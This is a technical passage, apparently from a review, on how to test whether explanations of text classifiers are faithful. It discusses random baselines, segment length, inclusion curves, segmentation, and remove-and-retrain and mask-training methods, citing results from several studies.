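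Other experiments suggest that LIME itself isn't the main problem. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared LIME with random importance scores on the same trained models. They used three kinds of neural network to classify film reviews, tweets and pairs of sentences. Their overall score averages five properties, including agreement with human annotators and how much performance drops as the highest-scoring words are removed. LIME beat random scores in eight of the nine combinations. With BERT, it scored 0.553 against 0.185 on tweets and 0.604 against 0.517 on film reviews. The exception was a recurrent network on film reviews, which it classified badly (an F1 of 0.567).

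This average mixes faithfulness with other qualities, so it doesn't predict how LIME would do on sufficiency alone. The ERASER sufficiency scores for film reviews are more relevant, and in those LIME matched attention and did far better than random order. Long reviews may still be hard for LIME, since in the results of Atanasova and colleagues its margin over random was smallest on film reviews for all three kinds of network.

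A fair comparison of explanation methods keeps the explained model fixed. Treviso and Martins insist on this for their match rates, and their own experiment does it. They explained one recurrent network in several ways and trained a linear evaluator on the selected words, five per sentence for SST and ten per document for the other datasets. This is how often the evaluator predicted the gold label:

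| Dataset | Random | Gradient | Erasure | Attention | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 70.07 | 79.24 | 81.22 | 82.43 | 82.54 |
| IMDB | 66.67 | 83.93 | 88.72 | 89.46 | 88.96 |
| AgNews | 91.14 | 94.86 | 95.41 | 95.61 | 95.62 |
| Yelp | 53.06 | 62.86 | 68.90 | 70.18 | 68.78 |

Erasure takes the word with the most attention, blanks it out, runs the network again and repeats. Since it uses attention to find each word, it isn't surprising that the two methods nearly tie. Attention beats random and gradient selection on all four datasets, and the explained model is always the same, so it can't be the reason. Treviso and Martins didn't test LIME, so their results don't show whether attention or LIME selects better text.

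Wang and colleagues attribute attention's lead over LIME to the fact that attention is part of the model it explains, while LIME works on a finished model from outside. Their experiment can't support this explanation, because the neural network and the random forest may have learned to use different evidence. It does support a claim about whole systems, meaning a model together with its explanation method. FastText recovers the label better from segments chosen by BERT with SWIPE than from those chosen by BERT with attention, and both do better than random segments.

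Wang and colleagues also don't state whether the evaluator's accuracy measures agreement with the original model's prediction or with the gold label, although they repeat Rajagopal and colleagues' claim about recovering that prediction. If the original model gets 90% of the reviews right, its prediction and the gold label differ on one review in ten.

### What each control is for

Training on random segments shows how much of the score comes from the amount of text. On AgNews, a classifier trained on ten random words per article scored 91.14%. The articles average only about 30 words, and almost any part of a sports report is recognisably about sport. Without this random control, attention's 95.61% would seem to be due to good selection. Two of the main sources of retrained scores have no such control. Jain and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with older systems and with the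 full text, and Chrysostomou and Aletras compared attribution methods with each other and with the full text.

An evaluator could get a baseline score without reading anything by always predicting the majority class. Wang and colleagues don't report the class balance of IMDB Long. If 60% of the long reviews were positive, a random segment would add only about four points to that baseline.

Some tasks need a stricter version of this control because part of the input is always visible. In SNLI, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The linear evaluator of Treviso and Martins always received the whole second sentence, plus a few selected words from the first. With no words from the first sentence, it still matched the explained network's answer about 74% of the time, so most of the apparent success came from the second sentence, which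 no method had selected. Agreement rose to 75.83% with four random words and to 78.66% with four words chosen by attention.

**The full-text score** measures how well an evaluator performs when given the whole text. It is a reference point for that evaluator only, as the gap between fastText and BERT on IMDB Long shows.

**Fixed-position controls** test whether a selection method does more than find the place where evidence usually appears. Pang and Lee (2004), in *A Sentimental Education*, used this control long before FRESH. They first trained a program to tell opinionated sentences from factual ones, using review snippets, which are mostly opinion, and plot summaries, which are mostly fact. Then, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative film reviews, they trained and tested review classifiers on only the most opinionated sentences, the first sentences or the last sentences. The most opinionated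 sentences generally worked best. The last sentences worked much better than the first, which fits reviewers' tendency to begin with the plot and end with a verdict.

The opening is usually the best part of a news article to keep. *Investigating Text Shortening Strategy in BERT* (2024) compared ways of shortening Indonesian news articles and found that keeping the first 70 tokens worked best. For longer documents, *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* (2022) proposes a baseline that adds randomly chosen sentences to the first 512 tokens. A method meant to find the key passages of a long document should also beat this baseline.

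The lack of a fixed-position control is a serious gap in the SWIPE experiment, because the last 64 tokens of a film review might score far above the 64.35% of a random segment. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) argues that attribution methods can favour certain positions or words because of the method, the type of model or even the random seed, and tests for this with artificial texts made only of full stops and commas. A method that favoured the end of every text would do well on film reviews without revealing anything about the model.

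A classifier's accuracy on **the unselected remainder** shows how much evidence the selection left behind. Pang and Lee kept only the sentences their program had classed as opinion, which made up about 60% of the words. A simple word-based classifier (Naive Bayes) was right on 86.4% of the reviews using these sentences, compared with 82.8% using the full reviews. The same kind of classifier scored 71% on the discarded sentences. Half the reviews were positive, so chance accuracy was 50%, and the discarded sentences still held some evidence, but much less. This control works best when the selection is large. If 64 tokens are removed from a 689-word review, the remainder would probably score almost as well as the full text, however good the selection was.

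The program that chose these sentences was trained only to tell opinion from fact and had no access to the review classifier. Its selections explained none of the classifier's decisions, yet the classifier did better with them than with the full text. A selection can therefore be highly sufficient without explaining any model.

**Human selections** show how well the evaluator can classify texts from passages that people consider relevant. They aren't an upper limit either. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on human-marked passages from six datasets and compared its accuracy with that of RoBERTa trained on the full texts. They rate the human selections as strong for film reviews, MultiRC and checking claims against Wikipedia, but as poor for SST and detecting personal attacks in comments. So a method that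 matches the human selections has achieved a lot on some datasets and little on others.

### When people read the selections

Jain and colleagues did use a random control when they replaced the trained evaluator with people. They took 100 test documents each from Movies and MultiRC and showed the selections to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three workers classified each selection, and the majority decided the answer. This is the percentage of correct answers:

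| Selection shown | Movies | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Human-marked passages | 99 | 87 |
| FRESH, one span | 92 | 69 |
| FRESH, scattered words | 87 | 65 |
| Lei and colleagues' method, one span | 88 | 57 |
| Lei and colleagues' method, scattered words | 84 | 66 |
| Random, one span | 84 | 65 |
| Random, scattered words | 65 | 58 |

People did about as well with FRESH's selections as the trained classifiers did, but they did nearly as well with random spans. The spans averaged more than 200 words, and most spans of that length from a film review reveal the reviewer's opinion, wherever they come from. The readers' confidence was also similar, averaging 3.31 with FRESH's spans and 3.18 with random ones on a scale from 1 to 4.

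The format of the random control greatly affects the comparison. On Movies, FRESH's scattered words beat random scattered words by 22 points, but its spans beat random spans by only 8. Comparing spans with scattered random words would give the method credit for the readability of ordinary sentences. Wang and colleagues avoided this by comparing segments with random segments of the same length.

With 100 documents, even the 8-point lead isn't conclusive, since it is less than twice its standard error. On MultiRC, FRESH's spans led random spans by four correct answers. The human-marked passages led FRESH by 18, so the passages contained evidence that FRESH often missed. Some of the 65% for random spans may come from general knowledge. For example, one question is about how a person differs from their mirror reflection, and most people can judge an answer to that without the passage. A group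 that saw only the questions and proposed answers would have shown how often this happened, but the study didn't include one.

### Random order and empty input as zero points

Scores computed on the explained model itself need a baseline just as much. Chrysostomou and Aletras found this when they trained BERT on one kind of review and tested explanations of its predictions on another. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores often improved on the unfamiliar text, although the researchers had expected the explanations to get worse.

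Sufficiency can rise on unfamiliar text even when words are selected at random. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, the sufficiency of scaled attention (higher is better) rose from 0.32 on Yelp to 0.45 on SST, while that of random words rose from 0.23 to 0.41. Scaled attention's margin over random therefore shrank from 0.09 to 0.04 even though its score rose. Two gradient-based methods scored the same as random words on SST. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend considering an attribution method on unfamiliar text only if it beats the random baseline, and treating a larger margin as a sign of greater faithfulness. The first recommendation is sound, but margins are harder to compare across datasets because a high random score leaves less room for improvement.

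Carton and colleagues chose a different zero point, the model's output when the input is empty. They had noticed that a classifier of personal attacks predicts "no attack" for an empty comment. An empty selection then looks almost perfectly sufficient for any harmless comment, because the model loses hardly any confidence without the text. Write *p* for the confidence in the class that the model predicted from the full text. Their sufficiency score, where higher is better, and its normalised version are

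Suff(selection) = 1 − max(0, *p*(full text) − *p*(selection))

NormSuff(selection) = (Suff(selection) − Suff(empty)) / (1 − Suff(empty))

For comprehensiveness, they divide the ordinary score by the *null difference*, which is the drop in the model's confidence when the entire text is removed. They limit both normalised scores to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's confidence that a friendly comment is not an attack is 0.98 on the full text, 0.96 on the selection and 0.95 on an empty input. The selection's raw sufficiency is 0.98, but the empty input scores 0.97, so the normalised score is only 0.01/0.03, or 0.33. For an insulting comment, the model's confidence in "attack" is 0.95 on the full text, 0.90 on the selection and 0.05 on an empty input. The raw score is 0.95, slightly lower than for the friendly comment, but the normalised score is 0.85/0.90,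 or 0.94. The normalised score is unstable when the null difference is small. At a null difference of 0.03, a change of 0.01 in the model's confidence moves the score by a third, and at zero the score is undefined.

In Carton and colleagues' data, comprehensiveness differed between supported and refuted claims on the claim-checking dataset, but it was about even after normalisation. On film reviews and MultiRC, a difference between the classes remained after normalisation, so the model's default answer can't explain that difference.

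Comparing sufficiency scores across models can also be misleading. In five of the six datasets, the same human-marked passages were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, although RoBERTa was the most accurate model. RoBERTa's scores also kept changing during training after its accuracy had settled, sometimes by enough to determine which of two closely matched explanation methods scored higher.

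A random control is still needed when a selection is compared with an empty input. The empty input shows whether the selection adds anything to the model's default answer, but testing whether the words were chosen better than chance requires a comparison with random words. Chrysostomou and Aletras used both. On SST, after normalisation against an empty input, random words still scored 0.38 for sufficiency, compared with 0.42 for attention and 0.51 for scaled attention.

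## How does the length of the selected segment change the result?

Wang and colleagues repeated their test on long film reviews with longer segments. The evaluator was again fastText, which scored 82.44% on the full text. This was its accuracy (%) on the segments:

| Segment length (tokens) | Random | LIME | Attention | SWIPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.35 | 64.88 | 77.24 | 81.75 |
| 128 | 68.91 | 68.97 | 77.19 | 81.06 |
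| 256 | 72.31 | 73.21 | 77.93 | 82.02 |
| 512 | 76.39 | 78.09 | 79.42 | 81.01 |

With longer segments, scores rose by 12 points for random selection, 13 for LIME and 2 for attention. SWIPE's score varied by about one point, or 19 reviews, which may well be noise. Its lead over random selection therefore shrank from 17.4 points to 4.6.

The methods converge because a long segment covers most of the review. The reviews average 689 words, and BERT splits some words into several tokens, so a typical review might have 800 tokens. A 64-token segment is 8% of such a review, and a 512-token segment is 64%. Any two 512-token segments of that review share at least 224 tokens, so methods that select different segments still give the evaluator much of the same text. There are also fewer segments to choose from, perhaps a dozen at 64 tokens but only two or three at 512. SWIPE had little room to improve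 with length, because fastText already scored nearly as well on its shortest segments as on the full text.

LIME beats random selection by 1.7 points, or 32 reviews, at 512 tokens, but this may be simply because its evaluator received more text. If an 800-token review is split into pieces of 512 and 288 tokens, random selection picks the shorter piece half the time, while a rule that counts keywords favours the longer one.

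Changing the segment length can also change the model being explained. SWIPE and the attention network encode each segment separately, so a version that uses 512-token segments is a different classifier from one that uses 64-token segments. Wang and colleagues found that SWIPE's accuracy on whole documents rises with segment length and drops sharply when segments are very short. They recommend the length at which it reaches 97% of its best accuracy, which was 64 tokens for film reviews and 152 for scientific papers averaging about 10,000 words. This "sweet spot" balances accuracy against training time and doesn't indicate how much text an explanation needs.

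### The share of the gap that a method closes

The share of the gap between random selection and the full text, used above to compare methods at 64 tokens, also shows how each method changes with length:

share of gap closed = (method − random) / (full text − random)

Wang and colleagues don't report this ratio, but it follows from their accuracies:

| Segment length (tokens) | Full text − random (points) | LIME | Attention | SWIPE |
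|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 18.09 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 128 | 13.53 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 256 | 10.13 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 512 | 6.05 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Attention's accuracy rises with length while its share of the gap falls, because the extra text helps random selection more than it helps attention.

The ratio becomes unstable as the gap shrinks from 18 points to 6. SWIPE's share falls by 0.20 between the shortest and longest segments, and more than half of that fall comes from a 0.74-point drop in its accuracy, which is less than one standard error. The full-text score is also uncertain. Changing it by one point in either direction would give SWIPE a share between 0.91 and 1.02 at 64 tokens, but between 0.66 and 0.91 at 512 tokens. The ratios for long segments are therefore too imprecise for fine comparisons and should always be reported with the raw accuracies.

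Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, rescale scores from the explained model in a similar way. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the model's average loss of confidence as the *N* words of a document disappear one by one:

AOPC = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the first *i* words)]

Removing the least important words first and averaging the drop in the model's output over every length gives a sufficiency score, where lower is better. Edin and colleagues show that this score depends on the model as well as the explanation. They use two linear models with four features each, so the correct importance scores are known exactly. The features contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 to the first model's output, and 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 to the second's. A perfect explanation scores (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 1.0)/4 = 0.50 on the first model and (0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 1.0)/4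 = 0.35 on the second. The second score is better only because that model relies mostly on one feature.

Real classifiers differ even more. On the same dataset, the highest possible AOPC averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Edin and colleagues therefore compute

normalised AOPC = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The two limits are the best and worst possible orders of removal for a given model and text. Trying every order finds them for short texts, and an approximate search estimates them for longer ones. Random selection and full text are looser reference points, and a method's result can fall outside the range between them.

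### More text doesn't always help

Jain and colleagues expected accuracy to rise with the length of the selection, so they compared methods at one fixed length per dataset. They also tested FRESH and the method of Lei and colleagues at two lengths on each of their five datasets, and concluded that FRESH remains effective when it keeps less text. Lei and colleagues' method needed a new search for training settings at each length, and in many training runs the selecting network ended up keeping the whole document or nothing. Testing two lengths is enough to check that a ranking doesn't depend on one particular length, but not to show where extra text stops helping.

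Treviso and Martins varied the length more widely on IMDB and SNLI. The rate at which their linear evaluator matched the explained network's predictions first rose with the number of selected words and then fell. They argue that neither extreme gives the evaluator any information about the network, because with no words it receives no message and with all the words it is just another classifier applied to the full document. On SNLI, where the evaluator always received the second sentence, selecting just one word raised the match rate by at least four points.

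The evaluator may partly cause the fall at longer lengths. In a linear model, a long plot summary can outweigh the few words that decided the network's prediction. BERT might learn to ignore the summary.

People seem to need more text than a trained evaluator does. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, trained five versions of a system that selects text and classifies it, with selections of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of a film review. They chose 100 reviews that the system had classified correctly and asked workers to guess the sentiment from the selections or from random text of equal length. This is how well the workers identified the negative reviews, as F1 scores:

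| Share of text shown | System's selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Here the advantage over random selection grows with length, at least up to 40%, whereas in the SWIPE experiment it was largest for the shortest segments. FastText could learn which fragments go with which label from about 1,800 training segments, while the workers had only their knowledge of English. A tenth of a review with the gaps replaced by dots is hard to read however the words were chosen. The selection methods also differ, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of the reader.

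With 10% of the text kept, the workers' overall accuracy was 0.61 with the system's selections and 0.63 with random ones. Shen and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between the two groups, but they compared which labels the workers chose, not how often the workers were right, so the accuracies are best treated as a tie. A tie still counts against very short selections, and Shen and colleagues note that most earlier studies kept only 10% to 30% of the text on this dataset.

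### Choosing a length for each document

Selecting a fixed percentage of the text can make the segment too short for one document and too long for another. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, give the example "It's just incredibly dull", where a limit of 20% left only "incredibly". They propose choosing the length separately for each text. With a limit of 40%, their method kept "incredibly dull".

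The method starts with importance scores from any attribution method and a maximum length *N*. It hides the highest-scoring word, then the top two, and so on up to *N*, and runs the model being explained on each shortened text. It then selects the set of top words whose removal changes the model's output probabilities the most. It doesn't train a new classifier. To save time on long documents, Chrysostomou and Aletras increased the number of hidden words in steps of 2% of the text, which made the procedure about seven times faster.

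The average selection shrank from 20% to 16% of the text on SST and AgNews, from 20% to 15% on MultiRC, and from 10% to 7% on Evidence Inference. This hardly matters on short texts, where a cut of four percentage points is about one token, according to the extended version of the paper, *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021). On MultiRC, a cut of six points is about 20 tokens.

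Chrysostomou and Aletras compared the new selections with fixed-length ones for six attribution methods, four datasets and both selection formats (top words and spans). The new selections had lower sufficiency in 42 of the 48 comparisons, usually by 10% to 30%. Their comprehensiveness was equal or better in every comparison on MultiRC and Evidence Inference, by up to 50%, but on SST it was never better and often worse. The gains in comprehensiveness are less impressive than they look because the method chooses the length by the effect of removing words, which is nearly what comprehensiveness measures. The method doesn't check whether the selection alone is enough for the prediction, so a designer who wanted short but sufficient selections would have to run the model on the selections themselves.

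Some attention layers also determine the segment's length for each text. Treviso and Martins used sparse variants, which give many words a weight of exactly zero, and selected every word with a weight above zero. On Yelp, one variant kept 61 words per review on average, and the evaluator's prediction matched the explained network's on 81.38% of reviews. With only the ten highest-weighted words from the same network, it matched on 82.20%, so selecting every word with a non-zero weight evidently includes many that the evaluator doesn't need.

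A third option is to fix the total amount of selected text for the dataset and let each document's share vary. Jain and colleagues tried this with FRESH, guaranteeing each document a minimum. For continuous spans, the shared budget gave a lower average F1 than a fixed share per document in all ten comparisons, and the p-value was below 0.05 in five of them. The largest loss was 4.3 points, on AgNews with gradient scores. These results contradict the paper's claim that the two methods did about equally well, with no statistically significant differences. For scattered words, there was no clear difference.

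When selections can vary in length, negative reviews may tend to get longer ones, and a classifier trained on the selections can then use length to predict the label. Random segments of one fixed length don't provide this information, so they are no longer a fair control. Each random segment should have the same length as the selection it replaces.

### Inclusion curves

An experimenter can test many lengths instead of one and plot the results as an inclusion curve. The curve shows performance as the share of text kept rises from 0% to 100%, starting with the words that the explanation method ranks highest. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, build these curves with a single evaluator trained on inputs with random parts hidden, so it can handle selections of any length. All methods tie at both ends of the curve, where the evaluator receives either no text or all of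 it. A good method's curve rises steeply at the start. Some curves rise above the full-text score, which can be a sign that the selection leaks the label.

The area under the curve gives the average performance over all lengths as one number. The ERASER scores are a coarse version of this for the explained model, averaged over only five lengths. Brinner and Zarrieß similarly add up scores at several percentages to avoid depending on one threshold.

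Jethani and colleagues measure performance by log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigns to the correct label. A probability of 100% scores 0, and a probability of 50% scores −0.69. They tested eight methods on hospital discharge summaries, predicting whether the patient would be readmitted within 30 days. The areas ranged from −0.635 for integrated gradients to −0.614 for LIME and a variant of SHAP, another attribution method. These correspond to typical probabilities of 53% and 54% for the correct label, so the choice of method made little practical difference on this task.

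Two methods with the same area under the curve can also differ at the length that matters to a reader. Suppose method A scores 80% with a tenth of the text and 84% with half of it, while method B scores 74% and 90%. Both average 82%, but A is better for a reader who will see only a tenth.

Jethani and colleagues suggest using the curve to check, for example, whether the top 10% of features account for 90% of a model's accuracy. Interpreting the curve this way requires a second curve for random selection, because on short texts such as the AgNews articles, even random words can score almost as well as the full text.

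### Why no ranking is best at every length

An inclusion curve follows one ranking, so each selection contains all the shorter ones. Jethani and colleagues describe a case with three features where this is a problem. The first two features predict the label perfectly together but poorly on their own, while the third predicts it almost perfectly by itself. No ranking can select both the best single feature, which is the third, and the best pair, which is the first and second, because the top two features in a ranking always include the top one.

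For a version with words, imagine reviews made up of "very" or "not", then "good" or "bad", then a rating of one or five stars. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, "very bad" and "not good" are negative, and all four pairs are equally common. The star rating is misprinted in 5% of reviews, independently of the words. "Good" alone reveals nothing, because half the reviews that contain it say "not good". An ideal evaluator would have these accuracies (%):

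| Order of selection | One part kept | Two parts kept | All three kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars first | 95 | 95 | 100 | 96.7 |
| Both words first | 50 | 100 | 100 | 83.3 |
| Best choice at each length | 95 | 100 | 100 | 98.3 |

The ranking with the larger area puts the stars first, but it is the wrong choice for anyone who wants two parts, because each word is useless without the other and adding just one to the stars doesn't help. A method that doesn't have to extend its previous selection can make the selections in the last row. Wang and colleagues' test allows this, since the best 128-token segment need not contain the best 64-token one. Their four accuracies therefore don't form an inclusion curve in the strict sense.

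### Where the text is cut

The way a document is divided determines which selections are possible. Wang and colleagues describe three ways to do it:

- **Fixed windows** have the same number of tokens, which makes a random control easy. But a boundary can fall between "not" and "good". Wang and colleagues let neighbouring windows overlap, which reduces this problem without removing it.
- **Punctuation** keeps sentences whole, but their lengths vary. If a method prefers long sentences, a random sentence is too short to be a fair control. Whole sentences can also mislead, as in "The critics called it a masterpiece. They are wrong."
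- **Dialogue turns** follow the structure of a conversation. A turn such as "Yes, please" may settle that a customer wants a hotel, but an evaluator can't know this without the question before it.

Explanations built from different units can differ in length. For each document, Sun sets a number of distinct tokens and applies it to every method, so that a method that selects long phrases doesn't get extra text.

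The choice of unit also affects how well LIME can estimate importance. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* that a passage of 138 words has about 10⁴¹ combinations of present and absent words. If the same passage has five sentences, it has only about 34 combinations of sentences, and 20 trials cover more than half of them. They tested this on a task where a classifier decides whether a passage answers a question, counting the sentence with the answer as the correct explanation. Their sentence-based method scored 88.55 out of 100 for overlap with the correct sentence after ten trials per passage. LIME, with its word scores summed for each sentence, scored 37.70 after ten trials and 58.04 after a hundred.

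Rychener and colleagues also changed which deletions they tried, so the unit may not explain the whole difference. The task also favours sentences, because the correct explanation is always a whole sentence. Still, LIME might have done better on the long film reviews if it had removed whole segments instead of single words.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that segmentation can hide what a model uses. The researchers applied LIME to a classifier that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices and forms. LIME hides regions of an image just as it removes words from a text. The researchers divided the pages into regions either with SLIC, a standard method that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, or by drawing boxes around the printed text. Repeated runs of LIME ranked the regions more consistently with text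 boxes (rank correlation 0.93, against 0.79 for SLIC). The insertion score, which is the area under an inclusion curve for the classifier's own confidence, was 0.76 with text boxes and 0.37 with SLIC.

Part of the difference in insertion scores may come from the background. When Telnoff and colleagues added one region covering everything outside the text boxes, the insertion score fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Scores for different segmentations are hard to compare if one segmentation leaves part of the page always visible.

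Many documents in this collection carry an identification code that reveals their type, and classifiers are known to use it. In 15 of the 60 documents Telnoff and colleagues examined, LIME ranked the code as the most important region when the regions were text boxes. When SLIC defined the regions, LIME placed the code in the top five for only 5 of those 15 documents, and the code's average rank in the other ten was about 39. SLIC's regions often merged the code with the surrounding background. The comparison somewhat favors text boxes because it includes only documents where they had already ranked the code first, but a drop from first to an average of about 39th is too large to dismiss.

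Long text segments can hide a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. If a 512-token window contains both the header word "Posting" and several paragraphs about religion, an explanation that selects the window doesn't show which of them the newsgroup classifier used. The evaluator may classify the window correctly whichever one it used. If the segments were single words, "Posting" could rank first.

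## Why train a new classifier instead of testing the original one?

The ERASER sufficiency score is computed by giving the selected segments to the original classifier, since that is the classifier the explanation should account for. But a review cut down to "plot dull flat" is an out-of-distribution input, so the prediction may change because the input is odd rather than because evidence is missing. Training a new classifier on the selected segments avoids this ambiguity, but the test is then run on a different classifier from the one being explained.

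### Odd input or missing evidence

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much unusual inputs can affect a classifier, using photographs instead of text. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of the test images in ImageNet, a large photo collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. The same kind of network, trained from scratch on images altered this way, reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the evidence, but the original network couldn't use it.

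Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find the usual argument incomplete. When one trained classifier's confidence drops after part of the input is replaced, the replacement clearly caused the drop. They object instead that the size of the drop depends on factors the test isn't meant to measure, such as the random seed.

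They imagine a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. A tester hides a word by replacing it with a mask token, a placeholder for missing text. The training data contain no mask tokens, so the classifier's response to one depends largely on its random starting values and training settings. Suppose the classifier calls "dull" negative with confidence 0.90. Its confidence that the mask token is negative might be 0.20 after one training run and 0.80 after another. The measured importance of "dull" would then be 0.70 or 0.10, although both runs learned the same thing about the word.

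A classifier's accuracy also depends on how the words are hidden. Hase and colleagues hid the same random words in five ways. For BERT on film review sentences, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower when they set the hidden words' vectors to zero than when they used mask tokens. Sufficiency scores from papers that hide text differently are therefore hard to compare.

### Remove and retrain

The solution that Hooker and colleagues proposed is *remove and retrain*, or ROAR:

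1. Train a classifier and use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images, and test it on the altered test images.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a network trained on images with random pixels replaced.

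A better ranking makes accuracy fall more. Three common methods, including integrated gradients, seemed to work well without retraining, but after retraining they were no better than random ranking and often worse.

The same paper describes the opposite test, *keep and retrain*, which replaces everything except the top-ranked pixels. This is the image counterpart of the retrained sufficiency test, and a good ranking should preserve accuracy. The test barely separated the methods, which isn't surprising when a random tenth of the pixels is enough for 63.53% accuracy. Long text segments caused the same problem in the SWIPE experiment.

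Both tests require a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ranking methods on three image collections, with five levels of removal and five of keeping. This made 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports a smaller comparison with eight methods, five levels and three runs each. Even those 120 training runs were too many to do on ImageNet, so the experiment used a collection of small images.

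Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the ranking, but they argue that the test is still meaningful. If accuracy falls, the original network very probably used the removed pixels. If it doesn't, either the pixels were useless to the network or other pixels carry the same information.

Hooker and colleagues' own artificial example shows that retraining can also hide what the original classifier used. Only four of the 16 features in the data are related to the label, and a deliberately bad ranking puts the other 12 first. Without retraining, removing those 12 quickly ruins the accuracy of a linear classifier, which they treat as a false alarm. With retraining, accuracy holds until all 12 are gone.

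But the original classifier does use those 12 features. The formula that generates the data includes the same random disturbance in all 16 features, and this disturbance is much larger than the signal. The classifier can estimate the disturbance from the 12 features and subtract it from the other four. Removing the 12 makes this subtraction fail, but a retrained classifier can cancel the disturbance by comparing the four remaining features with each other. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original classifier used the 12 features, even though the test with retraining correctly showed that a classifier can predict the label without them.

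### Ranking again after every round

Redundancy is a particular problem in text. If a classifier relies on "great" in "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful ranking puts that word first. But a classifier retrained with "great" masked can use "liked" instead, so accuracy stays high and the faithful ranking scores poorly.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, deal with this by ranking the words again after each round of masking. They mask the top 10% of the words, train a new classifier, use it to rank the remaining words, mask another 10%, and continue until no words are left. Once "great" is gone, "liked" should rise to the top of the new ranking and be masked in the next round. With five random seeds, this takes about 50 trainings for each importance measure, dataset and type of classifier. That was feasible because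 one of their classifiers was a small recurrent network and the other, RoBERTa, was already pretrained and needed only fine-tuning, a short additional training.

They summarise the results as a relative area:

score = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked)

A method scores 100% if accuracy drops to its floor at once, 0% if it does no better than random masking, and less than 0% if it does worse. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored −13.9% with the recurrent network and 56.7% with RoBERTa. On IMDB, plain gradients scored 3.1% and 25.4%, respectively. A method that works for one type of classifier may therefore fail for another. Each score is for a type of classifier on a dataset, not a single trained copy, so this test can't check the explanations of one classifier already in use.

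Retraining can introduce a leak as well. Madsen and colleagues compute importance for the gold label, so they tend to mask "bad" in negative reviews but not in positive ones. A new classifier can then learn that a review with a visible "bad" is positive. On one set of artificial question-answering texts, performance rose slightly as they masked more words. A leak raises accuracy, so in a removal test it makes an explanation look less faithful than it is. If the tester keeps the top-ranked words instead, the higher accuracy makes the explanation look better.

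### Training the explained model on masked text

Another option is to train the explained model on fragments from the start. Hase and colleagues put every training document into the batch twice with the same label, once whole and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words visible. They trained the classifier only once, on twice as many inputs. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. On text with random words hidden, it was up to 22.9 points higher than for an ordinary classifier, and the method of hiding words no longer made much difference.

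Mask training changed the sufficiency scores enough to reverse the ranking of two explanation methods on SNLI. LIME's score rose from 0.20 with ordinary classifiers to 0.27 with mask-trained ones, where lower is better. The score for Anchors, a method that looks for a few words that almost always preserve the prediction, rose from 0.12 to 0.31.

Hase and colleagues also tried many random selections for each text and kept the one with the best score. These selections scored −0.02 on ordinary classifiers, which would mean that the selected words were fully sufficient, and 0.15 on the mask-trained classifiers. Hase and colleagues suggest that a classifier not trained on fragments is easier to push to extreme confidence, so a long enough search will find a fragment that does it.

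Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, use a similar recipe. They leave half of each batch whole and, in the other half, mask a random share of the words, from none to all. RoBERTa lost no accuracy on ordinary text across 16 datasets, although it needed up to about twice as many passes through the training data. The larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly on two artificial datasets. After this one training, the recursive masking test needs no retraining, because the tester can mask more and more of the text and rerun the same classifier.

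Madsen and colleagues also checked whether masked text had become familiar to the mask-trained classifiers. With every word masked, a classifier can do no better than always choose the most common class. The mask-trained classifiers matched that baseline, while the ordinary ones did worse. Explanation methods don't mask at random, however, so they also compared the network's internal vectors for text masked by each method with those for randomly masked text. Only the mask-trained classifiers passed this check consistently.

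Masked training comes closest to resolving the dilemma, since the tester examines the same classifier that users will rely on. But developers have to adopt it before deployment. If a hospital already uses an ordinary classifier, a mask-trained copy is another substitute for it. The copy may also work differently, because training that often leaves only a few random words visible favors learning many separate clues. On film review sentences, plain gradients scored 40.4% in the masked training test and 26.1% in the recursive retraining test. The two tests use different classifiers, so the higher score doesn't show that the explanations became more faithful.

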